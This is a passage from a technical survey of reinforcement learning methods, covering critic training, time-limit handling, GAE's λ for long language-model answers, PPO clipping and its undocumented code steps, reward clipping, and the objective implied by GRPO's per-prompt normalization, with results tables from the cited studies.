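To test this in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues evaluated expert policies for simulated robots with two methods. Bellman residual minimization follows the full gradient of the squared Bellman error. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed while it updates the estimate, as the semi-gradient does. The datasets came from the expert itself or from noisier versions of it. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value:

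| Noise in the data | Full gradient: squared Bellman error | Full gradient: value error | Fixed target: squared Bellman error | Fixed target: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With noise at 0.5, the full-gradient method had a Bellman error thousands of times smaller than the fixed-target method's, but a value error six times larger. The fixed-target method, whose update doesn't follow the gradient of the Bellman error, was more accurate on every noisy dataset for all five robots. The Bellman error can still be useful, since Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with the value error among critics trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own data.

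### When an episode runs out of time

A critic's target also depends on what the code does at the end of an episode. In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step and could go on forever, every state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at γ = 0.99. Programmers often stop such episodes after a fixed number of steps to give the agent more varied experience. On the last step before the cutoff, the target should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but it is 1 if the code treats the cutoff as a real ending.

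The same state may also occur in the middle of another episode, where the target is close to 100. If the critic's input doesn't include the time, it learns a single average for both situations, which depends on how often the policy is in that state when time runs out.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argues that the right fix depends on the intended goal. If the agent should collect as much reward as possible before the deadline, the cutoff is a real ending and the agent needs to observe the remaining time. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the code should still bootstrap from the last state.

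Three agents trained on the same reward in a small gridworld learned different behavior. Reaching one corner gave a reward of 50, reaching another gave 20, and each move gave -1. Episodes lasted three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent that could observe the time remaining stayed put when both goals were out of reach, and an agent that bootstrapped at the cutoff headed for the more valuable goal.

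Pardo and colleagues found similar effects with PPO on simulated robots. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved performance and stability on many of the 19 control tasks they tested. Without that input, PPO often diverged when γ was 1. On Hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, the agent that received the remaining time learned to dive forward just before time ran out. An agent that instead bootstrapped at the cutoff trained on episodes of a few hundred steps but learned to hop for at least a million. The dive resulted from how the time limit was treated, rather than from the reward.

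OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between agents and environments, did not clearly separate the two kinds of ending. Its successor has a separate signal for each, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium*. Termination means the task has ended, so the value afterwards is zero. Truncation means time ran out, so the algorithm should use the critic's estimate for the last state. In a car race, an agent trained with termination at the finish line has no reason to avoid a crash just beyond it, while one trained with truncation should drive as if the race continued. The training code still has to use the separate signals to compute the right target.

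### How much of the final reward reaches an early token

PPO turns the critic's estimates into an advantage for each action by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). GAE adds up the TD errors from the current step onward and multiplies each by γλ for every step of delay, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. For a language model with γ = 1 and a single reward $R$ at the last token, $T$, the sum equals

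$$\hat A_t=\underbrace{(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})}_{\text{the critic's later estimates}}+\underbrace{\lambda^{T-t}R}_{\text{the final reward}}-V(s_t).$$

At λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's current estimate, so later estimates don't affect it. At λ = 0, the advantage is the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next, and the final reward directly affects only the last token's advantage.

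When λ is between 0 and 1, the weight of the final reward shrinks exponentially with distance. At λ = 0.99, the final reward has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, for a token 1,000 places before the end. The rest of the weight is on the critic's later estimates, with 99% of the total on the next 460 tokens. An early token therefore becomes more likely if the critic's estimate rises over the next few hundred tokens, almost regardless of the checker's verdict on that answer.

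This is harmless if the critic is exact, because its estimates then already include the expected verdict. If the critic is wrong, the policy learns to produce text whose value the critic overestimates. For a fixed critic, GAE also has the same form as the update in the previous section, with TD errors as the rewards, λ as the inner discount, and no outer discount. It is therefore not necessarily the gradient of any function.

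An arbitrary critic can bias the policy gradient whenever λ is below 1, because the value estimates for later states then stay in the formula. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, accordingly treat critic error as a source of bias at every such setting. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias, which is true of the term $-V(s_t)$ because it is only a baseline, but not of the later estimates.

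The critic has its own λ, which sets how much it learns from the final reward and how much from its own later estimates. Qi and colleagues trained a model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should solve nearly all of them. With λ = 0.99, the critic soon explained almost all the variation in its targets, but training was unstable. Those targets contained the critic's own estimates, so fitting them closely did not show that the critic was accurate. Training the critic on the final reward alone (λ = 1) made learning faster and more stable.

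A lower λ can still be better for the policy. Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on real outcomes, kept its λ at 1 and varied only the policy's. Accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Even at 0.9, where the final reward has practically no direct weight on early tokens, the policy did better than at 1, where it learned from the final reward alone. The reward still reached the policy through the critic, with less noise. Standard PPO, which had neither the pretraining nor the separate λ, scored 5.6%.

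### Setting λ by the length of the answer

A fixed λ treats short and long answers differently. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, introduced a remedy that several groups adopted or adapted in 2026. For an answer of $L$ tokens it sets

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L},$$

where α is now a constant that the engineer chooses. The weight of the final reward at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length. In *VAPO*'s tests, accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 60% with this rule and 45% without it.

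But *VAPO* used α = 0.05, which gives the final reward a weight of only $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, at the first token. The improvement therefore can't have come from carrying the final reward back to the start of the answer. The rule did lengthen GAE's horizon to about 500 tokens in an answer of 10,000, compared with 20 at a fixed λ of 0.95.

The 2026 versions keep much more of the final reward. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) uses α = 1.5, which leaves the first token about 51%. Its method, which was also used to train the open model GLM-5.2, scored 74.8% on the BeyondAIME benchmark, compared with 70.8% for GRPO with the same clipping, but it differs from GRPO in several other ways. *Limite 1B* (2026) sets λ to $0.5^{1/L}$, so exactly half remains, and credits its gains partly to a better starting model. *Le Critique*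 (2026) tries λ ≈ 0.999888, which keeps 40% over 8,192 tokens, and warns that coarse comparisons can miss this range. Several earlier studies had compared λ = 1 only with values low enough to make the final reward's share negligible.

Qi and colleagues isolated the effect of λ more carefully. With λ fixed at 0.99, the model fitted their small training set fastest, but its accuracy on new problems then fell. With λ = 1, accuracy did not fall, but learning was slower. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4, which leaves about 8% of the final reward's weight at the first token, gave the best compromise.

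The largest comparison is by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, with more than 1,200 training runs. They ask how closely the update from a batch of $B$ episodes points along the true policy gradient. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the cosine for the average update and ν measures the noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot lift the result above $c$. Suppose a method that relies on a critic has $c$ = 0.8 and ν = 100, while one without a critic has $c$ = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 10 episodes the cosines are 0.24 and 0.10, so the critic helps. With 10,000 they are 0.80 and 0.95, and the critic's bias is now the larger problem.

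The training runs largely followed this pattern. With α = 0.1, which leaves the first token 0.000045 of the final reward, PPO usually led at small batch sizes, but GRPO, which has no critic, led at the largest in six of seven settings. With α at 0.5 or 1.5, GRPO led at the largest batch size in only three of eight settings. In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, relying more on the critic turned the average update further from that gradient as training went on. They did not measure this for language models, where the scores are the only evidence.

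Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, instead set λ to 0, but only on problems where the critic has proved accurate. On those problems, the model writes a chunk of up to 10,000 tokens, and the critic's estimate at the end of the chunk replaces the verdict. Their model scored 20.57% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-level proof problems, against 18.50% for GRPO, and it passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. Without the accuracy test, progress stalled early. The model also completes its answers on about a quarter of the trusted problems, so that the critic's estimates can still be compared with real verdicts.

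## What do clipping and the undocumented steps in PPO change?

PPO differs from REINFORCE in using a critic and in using each batch of data many times. REINFORCE takes one gradient step per batch, because after that step the data no longer come from the current policy. PPO keeps updating on the same batch because collecting data is slow. In a typical setup for simulated robots, it collects 2,048 time steps and passes over them ten times.

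### The clipped surrogate

To keep using old data, PPO weights each action by its probability ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose the old policy took an action with probability 0.2 and the updated policy takes it with probability 0.3. The updated policy is 1.5 times as likely to take the action, so the code multiplies the action's estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ by the ratio $\rho_t = 1.5$. The surrogate objective is the average of $\rho_t\hat A_t$ over the batch. This average corrects for the change in action probabilities but not for the resulting change in the states visited, so it is only reliable near the old policy.

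The gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\rho_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and every ratio starts at 1. The first step on each batch is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that maximizing this surrogate without a constraint would change the policy too much. They clip the ratio to within ε of 1 and take the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms:

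$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

With ε = 0.2, the usual setting, the rule works as follows:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
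| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |

Clipping removes the gradient when an action's probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction that the advantage favours. If a good action has become rarer or a bad one more common, the gradient remains and can correct the mistake. Such mistakes happen because all actions share one network, so an update for one action also changes the probabilities of others.

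Clipping doesn't bound the gradient when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high. The gradient is proportional to the ratio, so a bad action whose probability has grown fivefold is pushed down five times as hard as one whose probability hasn't changed. A good action that has become less likely has a ratio below 1, which keeps its gradient small.

If the code took only one step per batch, every ratio would be 1 and clipping would have no effect. Clipping therefore changes only the later steps on a batch, where it removes actions from the gradient once their probabilities have moved far enough. Because the limit is relative, clipping also lets a likely action's probability change more in absolute terms than a rare action's, which will matter when the reward is random.

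### A limit that the policy can cross

Schulman and colleagues claim only that clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio outside the interval. Clipping doesn't push a ratio back or stop other actions in the batch from pushing it further out. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) prove that a small step moves a clipped ratio further out whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves that ratio outward. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, they found that this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. Momentum can have the same effect, because it carries earlier gradients into the current step.

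On three of the simulated robots, more than 30% of the probability ratios ended outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on all tasks.

A ratio inside the interval doesn't guarantee a small change in the policy. Suppose a state has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. If an update leaves the first at 0.5 and changes the others to 0.4999 and 0.0001, the ratio for the sampled action is 1, but the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies is about 1.4. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, maximizes the unclipped surrogate under an explicit limit on the average KL divergence, and a typical limit is 0.07.

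Wang, He and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty that applies once the divergence passes a threshold. This raised the average score over ten runs from 3,276 to 4,085 on the walking robot Walker2d and from 2,849 to 3,264 on Hopper, but lowered it from 100 to 94 on Swimmer.

In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) let PPO finish with a batch and then multiplied the whole change in the parameters by a constant. The best constant improved on a heavily tuned PPO by 5% to 10% on two of three groups of tasks. On those tasks, then, the amount of change that clipping allowed was not the best one.

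### Clipping all four cases

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) argues that the unbounded case may matter more for language models. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the tokens of a sound reasoning step in a wrong answer get a negative advantage. If the probability of one of those tokens has risen since the answer was sampled, clipping doesn't limit how hard the update pushes it down. In the paper's experiments, only 0.215% of tokens had ratios above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40.

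The rule clips the ratio on both sides and multiplies it by the advantage, but omits PPO's minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. For a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, the term is −1.2, whereas PPO would give −5. The term is constant outside the clipping range, so a token there contributes nothing to the gradient.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. The last column shows entropy, which measures how varied the model's token choices are.

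| Clipping rule | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 17.3% | 61.1% | – |
| GRPO | 34.5% | 59.4% | 0.036 |
| GRPO, with negative advantages capped at a ratio of 3 | 34.5% | 61.7% | 0.032 |
| GRPO, with negative advantages capped at 1.2 | 37.7% | 67.2% | – |
| All four cases clipped | 38.3% | 70.3% | 0.39 |

Liu and Chen attribute the improvement to bounding the unbounded case, where they think a few extreme ratios cause the harm. Their results fit this explanation poorly. A cap of 3 already removes the extreme ratios, but it left average accuracy unchanged. Loosening the cap from 1.2 to 1.3 lowered entropy to 0.045, almost as low as under GRPO. The benefit seems to come from ignoring tokens whose ratios are only slightly past the limit. The evidence is also limited to one random seed and two small models of the same family.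 DAPO, a rival method that raises the upper limit instead, reached 36.5%, which was not significantly different from the result of Liu and Chen's method.

With ε = 0.2 in every case, their rule is PPO's clip without the minimum. Wang, He and colleagues had tried this on simulated robots, and it failed on every task because an action's probability could get stuck after moving the wrong way. The outcomes may differ because far more ratios left the interval in the robot tasks. Language model training also uses very small steps, so few tokens get stuck, and each new batch resets the ratios to 1.

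### How far PPO matched its theory on simulated robots

Between 2018 and 2020, a group based mainly at MIT published two studies of how PPO behaves in practice. Both used small networks on simulated robots, so their numbers may not carry over to language models.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared three components of PPO with the quantities they are meant to approximate.

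They first compared the gradient from a normal update, which used about 2,000 samples, with an average over about 10 million samples, which served as the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between the two was sometimes zero or negative. By itself, this doesn't show that PPO has a different objective, because noise cancels out in the average update. Updates can also make progress when the cosine is low. In a network with 5,000 parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so an average cosine of 0.1 would be well above chance. Wei and colleagues later separated the noise from the bias in the measurements described in the previous section.

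The critic's estimates differed from the true values by about 50%, although the critic fitted its training targets well. Qi and colleagues later found the same problem in language models.

The most serious result is that, near the current policy, a change that raised the surrogate could lower the true reward. With exact advantages and unlimited data, the surrogate and the true reward would have the same slope at the old policy, apart from the missing discount weight. The disagreement must therefore come from small batches, wrong advantages or steps that go too far. All three are properties of the algorithm as people run it and don't appear in the formula.

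### Steps that are only in the code

In their second study, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) read OpenAI's standard PPO code and found nine steps that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out.

| Step | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far each value estimate moves per batch |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the running standard deviation of a discounted sum of past rewards |
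| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards off at a preset limit, usually ±5 or ±10 |
| Observation normalization | Rescales the network's inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Observation clipping | Cuts the inputs off, usually at ±10 |
| Initialization | Starts from orthogonal weights, with a different scale for each layer |
| Learning rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks |
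| Activation function | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5 |

Most of these steps change how the network learns. Value clipping, reward scaling and reward clipping change what it learns from.

Value clipping copies the idea of the ratio clip. The critic's loss becomes

$$\max\Big[(V-V_{\text{target}})^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\,V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon)-V_{\text{target}}\big)^2\Big].$$

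If the old value estimate is 1, the target is 3 and ε is 0.2, the estimate gets no further gradient from this sample once it passes 1.2, because the larger of the two errors is then (1.2 − 3)² = 3.24, which doesn't depend on $V$. The limit is in the same units as the reward, so a task with values in the thousands would need a very large number of batches to correct an estimate, unless the code also scales the rewards.

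Dividing all rewards by a fixed positive number doesn't change which policy is best. But PPO's code divides them by a standard deviation that changes as the policy does, so the same reward can count for less late in training than early on. The code doesn't subtract the mean. If it did, a robot that earned 1 for every step it stayed upright would get 0 per step instead and have no reason to stay up.

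Engstrom and colleagues then tested all 16 on/off combinations of four of the steps, using the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a significant effect, and the highest scores came only with all three.

"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" also includes tests of PPO without the nine steps (PPO-M) and TRPO with them (TRPO+), to separate the effect of the steps from that of clipping. Each score below is an average over at least 80 agents.

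| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO-M (clip rule only) | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ (code steps only) | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO (both) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

PPO beats TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. How much of this gain comes from the undocumented steps depends on whether they are added before or after clipping. If clipping comes first, the steps account for the whole gain on Walker2d, 79% on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid. If the steps come first, they account for 52% on Walker2d, 90% on Hopper and more than the whole gain on Humanoid, where clipping then lowers the score. In either order, the steps account for at least half of the gain on each task.

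Engstrom and colleagues also conclude that the choice between PPO and TRPO hardly matters once both use the same undocumented steps. This overstates their similarity on Humanoid, where TRPO+ beat PPO by 224 points, well beyond the margin of error.

The undocumented steps also changed how far the policy moved with each update. PPO-M, which omits these steps, uses the same clipping rule as full PPO. On Humanoid, the KL divergence between successive policies kept rising in PPO-M, but in full PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell. The largest probability ratios exceeded the clipping limit in both.

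### Whether clipping is necessary

In the same study, PPO without clipping scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. That is 13% below PPO with clipping on Walker2d and about the same on the other two. Clipping mattered more in other experiments. Schulman and colleagues had tested PPO on seven tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Removing clipping lowered the average from 0.82 to −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one robot. Wang, He and colleagues found that training failed on all their tasks when they removed the clip or only widened it to 0.6, and they dispute the claim that clipping is unimportant.

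Different settings explain much of this conflict. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the version without clipping separately, and its learning rate ended up five to eight times lower than PPO's, while Schulman and colleagues kept the other settings fixed. A lower learning rate also keeps the policy close to the old one, so it can partly replace the clip. PPO seems to need some limit on how far the policy moves, and the clip is a convenient way to provide it.

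A much larger comparison, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), supports this reading. It implemented more than 50 design choices in a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. PPO's clipped loss did better than five alternatives on four of the five robots. The plain policy gradient was among the worst, probably because it doesn't work with several passes over the same data. The study did not test TRPO, so it doesn't show whether PPO or TRPO is better. Its score also rewards fast learning, which puts methods that need small steps at a disadvantage.

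The study confirmed that details outside the published algorithm can determine the result. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer raised the score on Humanoid by 66%, though papers rarely mention this choice. Normalizing the observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper.

The study by Andrychowicz and colleagues also revised some earlier findings. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold. Normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had found a related step helpful. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that they got a different result because they had switched value clipping off. If so, the effect of normalization depends on whether value clipping, another undocumented step, is also used.

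They also tested when to compute the advantages, a detail that the PPO paper doesn't mention. The original code computes them once per batch and reuses them while the policy and the critic change. Recomputing them before each pass over the data worked best.

### Clipped rewards pose a different task

Reward clipping can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent has time for only one of two routes. The first leads to two treasures worth 1 each, and the second leads to one treasure worth 10. The second route is better because its total reward is 10 rather than 2. If the code clips each reward at 1, the totals become 2 for the first route and 1 for the second, so an agent that learns perfectly will take the first route. Dividing every reward by 10 instead would keep the second route ahead, with totals of 0.2 and 1.

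The game's own reward function still gives 10, but the learning code clips it to 1 before using it, so someone who checked only the reward function would miss the change. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that, with clipping, if every nonzero reward is larger than 1, the agent maximizes how often it is rewarded instead of its total reward.

Clipping rewards to between -1 and 1 became common with DQN, the program that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. In Pong, no reward is larger than 1, so clipping has no effect. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring 1,600 points, but clipping reduces this to 1, the same as for a pellet.

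Engineers accept this because learning is very hard without reward clipping. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) measured the typical size of the gradient in 57 Atari games. Without clipping, it varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced that factor to just under 10,000.

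Pop-Art, an alternative to clipping, normalizes the critic's targets by a running mean and standard deviation. When these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. Large rewards therefore remain larger than small ones. In the experiments, the gradients varied by a factor of less than 100. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 Atari games, and its agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

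Training on the true reward lowered the score in some games. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and starts the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor is partly responsible. At 0.99, both agents consider only about the next dozen seconds, so the clipped reward compensated for their short-sightedness.

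The choice of benchmark may also partly explain the good scores with clipped rewards. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. A task with rare, large rewards would be a harder test of clipping.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) measured how much of clipping's benefit comes from easier learning. It trained single agents to play all 57 games. Without Pop-Art, the median score was about 60% of human level with clipped rewards and close to 0% with the true ones. With Pop-Art, which normalizes away differences in scale, the median was 110% with clipped rewards and 101% with the true ones, so the agent could learn from the true rewards almost as well as from the clipped ones.

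## Which objective does GRPO's normalization produce?

PPO's code divides rewards by one running standard deviation, so at any moment it scales rewards by the same factor in every situation. GRPO uses a separate standard deviation for each prompt. It samples a group of $G$ answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

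Suppose the checker marks two of eight answers correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If four of the eight are correct, the scores are +1 and −1, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes GRPO's objective, while subtracting the group mean only rescales it. The mean includes the answer being scored, so subtracting it multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$, which is the same for all prompts.

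### From scores to an objective

Write $p$ for the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. The true standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a large group's measured deviation comes close to it. The average update for the prompt is then the REINFORCE gradient, $\nabla p$, divided by that number:

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

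If rewards are right-or-wrong, groups are large, and there is no clipping or division by answer length, GRPO's effective objective is the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts, where $p$ is the success probability on each prompt, instead of the average of $p$ itself. Davis and Recht published this result in October 2025, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived the same function separately.

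Other methods climb other functions of $p$. As noted earlier, training only on correct answers (rejection sampling) climbs $\log p$ if the program samples until it has a fixed number of them. If it draws a fixed number of answers and skips prompts without a correct one, the function is only close to $\log p$. Davis and Recht also note that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give roughly the log-odds. The slope of each function is the weight that the method puts on $\nabla p$:

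| Method | Function | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | – | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Rejection sampling, unlimited answers | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 answers | near $\log p$ | 7.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Division by the variance, very large groups | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 4 | 101 |

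Despite these weights, GRPO still learns most from prompts of medium difficulty, because the update also depends on $\nabla p$, which is usually small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If $p$ is a logistic function of a single parameter, $\nabla p$ is $p(1-p)$, and GRPO's update is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 at the three success rates in the table.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact form of GRPO's update for a single group. The update is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers minus the average over the wrong ones, with this difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier would be the standard deviation squared.

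### Two prompts that compete for capacity

Suppose a model of limited capacity can reach a success rate of 0.75 on each of two prompts, or 0.99 on one and 0.50 on the other.

| Success rates | Mean of $p$ | Mean of $\log p$ | Mean of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.750 | −0.288 | 2.094 |
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.745 | −0.352 | 2.256 |

REINFORCE's objective and $\log p$ are both higher for the even pair. GRPO's objective is higher for the uneven pair, although that pair's mean accuracy is lower. On GRPO's scale, going from 0.75 to 0.99 adds 0.85, while falling from 0.75 to 0.50 subtracts only 0.52. Describing GRPO's division as extra weight for hard prompts is therefore misleading, because it also gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right.

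### Group size, the stabilizing constant and the choice of prompts

With groups of two, GRPO performs gradient ascent on the success probability $p$ itself rather than on the arcsine objective. A group with one correct and one wrong answer gives scores of +1 and −1, and any other group gives no update, so the average update is exactly $\nabla p$.

As groups get larger, the objective approaches the arcsine, but slowly for prompts with $p$ near 0 or 1. At $p$ = 0.01, more than 90% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so the weight is 2.6 instead of the arcsine's 10. In the two-prompt example, the uneven pair still scores higher with groups of eight, but only slightly, with a gain of 0.55 against a loss of 0.48.

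Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 responses at $p$ = 0.5, and 69 at $p$ = 0.05, for the average update to reach 95% of its large-group size. They also apply their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. There, the division raises the share of the gradient weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In 44% of groups of eight, the responses would be all correct or all incorrect, so the group would provide no learning signal.

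The code adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In a group of eight, the smallest nonzero deviation is 0.33, so an ε of 0.0001 makes almost no difference. With ε = 1, the divisor would stay between 1.33 and 1.5 for every mixed group, and the objective would be close to $p$. Davis and Recht plot this shift. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, optimizes $p$ itself.

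The objective also depends on how prompts are sampled, so two laboratories can run the same GRPO loss and optimize different objectives. A prompt that appears twice as often gets twice the weight, so every sampling rule defines its own objective, as Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompts Live on an Arc*. If a program mostly picks prompts near some target success rate, the objective becomes a smoothed count of the prompts whose success rate is above that target.

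### Whether the choice of function matters

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$. For a single prompt, maximizing any increasing function of $p$ is equivalent to maximizing $p$. As with $\log p$ earlier, a model that can solve every prompt also has the same optimum under all of these functions. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between the logistic and hinge losses, two standard losses for training classifiers, which give comparable results with enough data.

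The route to that shared optimum can still take very different amounts of time. Consider again a prompt whose success probability is a logistic function of its own parameter. If the parameter follows the average update, the time it needs, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, is:

| Function | From p = 0.01 to 0.5 | From p = 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ (REINFORCE) | 108 | 108 |
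| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO) | 20 | 20 |
| $\log p$ | 5.6 | 103 |

A higher learning rate could speed up REINFORCE on this one prompt, but a real run uses the same rate for all prompts, easy or hard. When training stops after a fixed budget, the function affects which prompts the model has learned by then.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm, which is the usual objective in supervised learning. The argument starts from the expansion

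$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Maximizing $\log p$ therefore raises pass@k, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, for every $k$, with each pass@k weighted by $1/k$. REINFORCE maximizes only the first term, pass@1.

The proposed method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In its simplest form, it averages the gradients of the correct answers, like rejection sampling with a fixed number of answers. With $N$ answers, it optimizes exactly the first $N$ terms of the sum, so extra answers change the objective as well as reducing noise, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

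The clearest test used image classification, where the exact gradient of $\log p$ is available. The classifier's guess was the action, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. REINFORCE barely improved on its low starting accuracy, while MaxRL came close to matching training with the exact gradient once it had enough samples. In a similar test in *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), GRPO did better than REINFORCE but still visibly worse than exact-gradient training. Both results are consistent with the times in the table.

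On a million generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat a version of REINFORCE with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. The language model experiments trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL's accuracy on a single attempt was similar to or better than GRPO's. In seven of the eight comparisons, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO.

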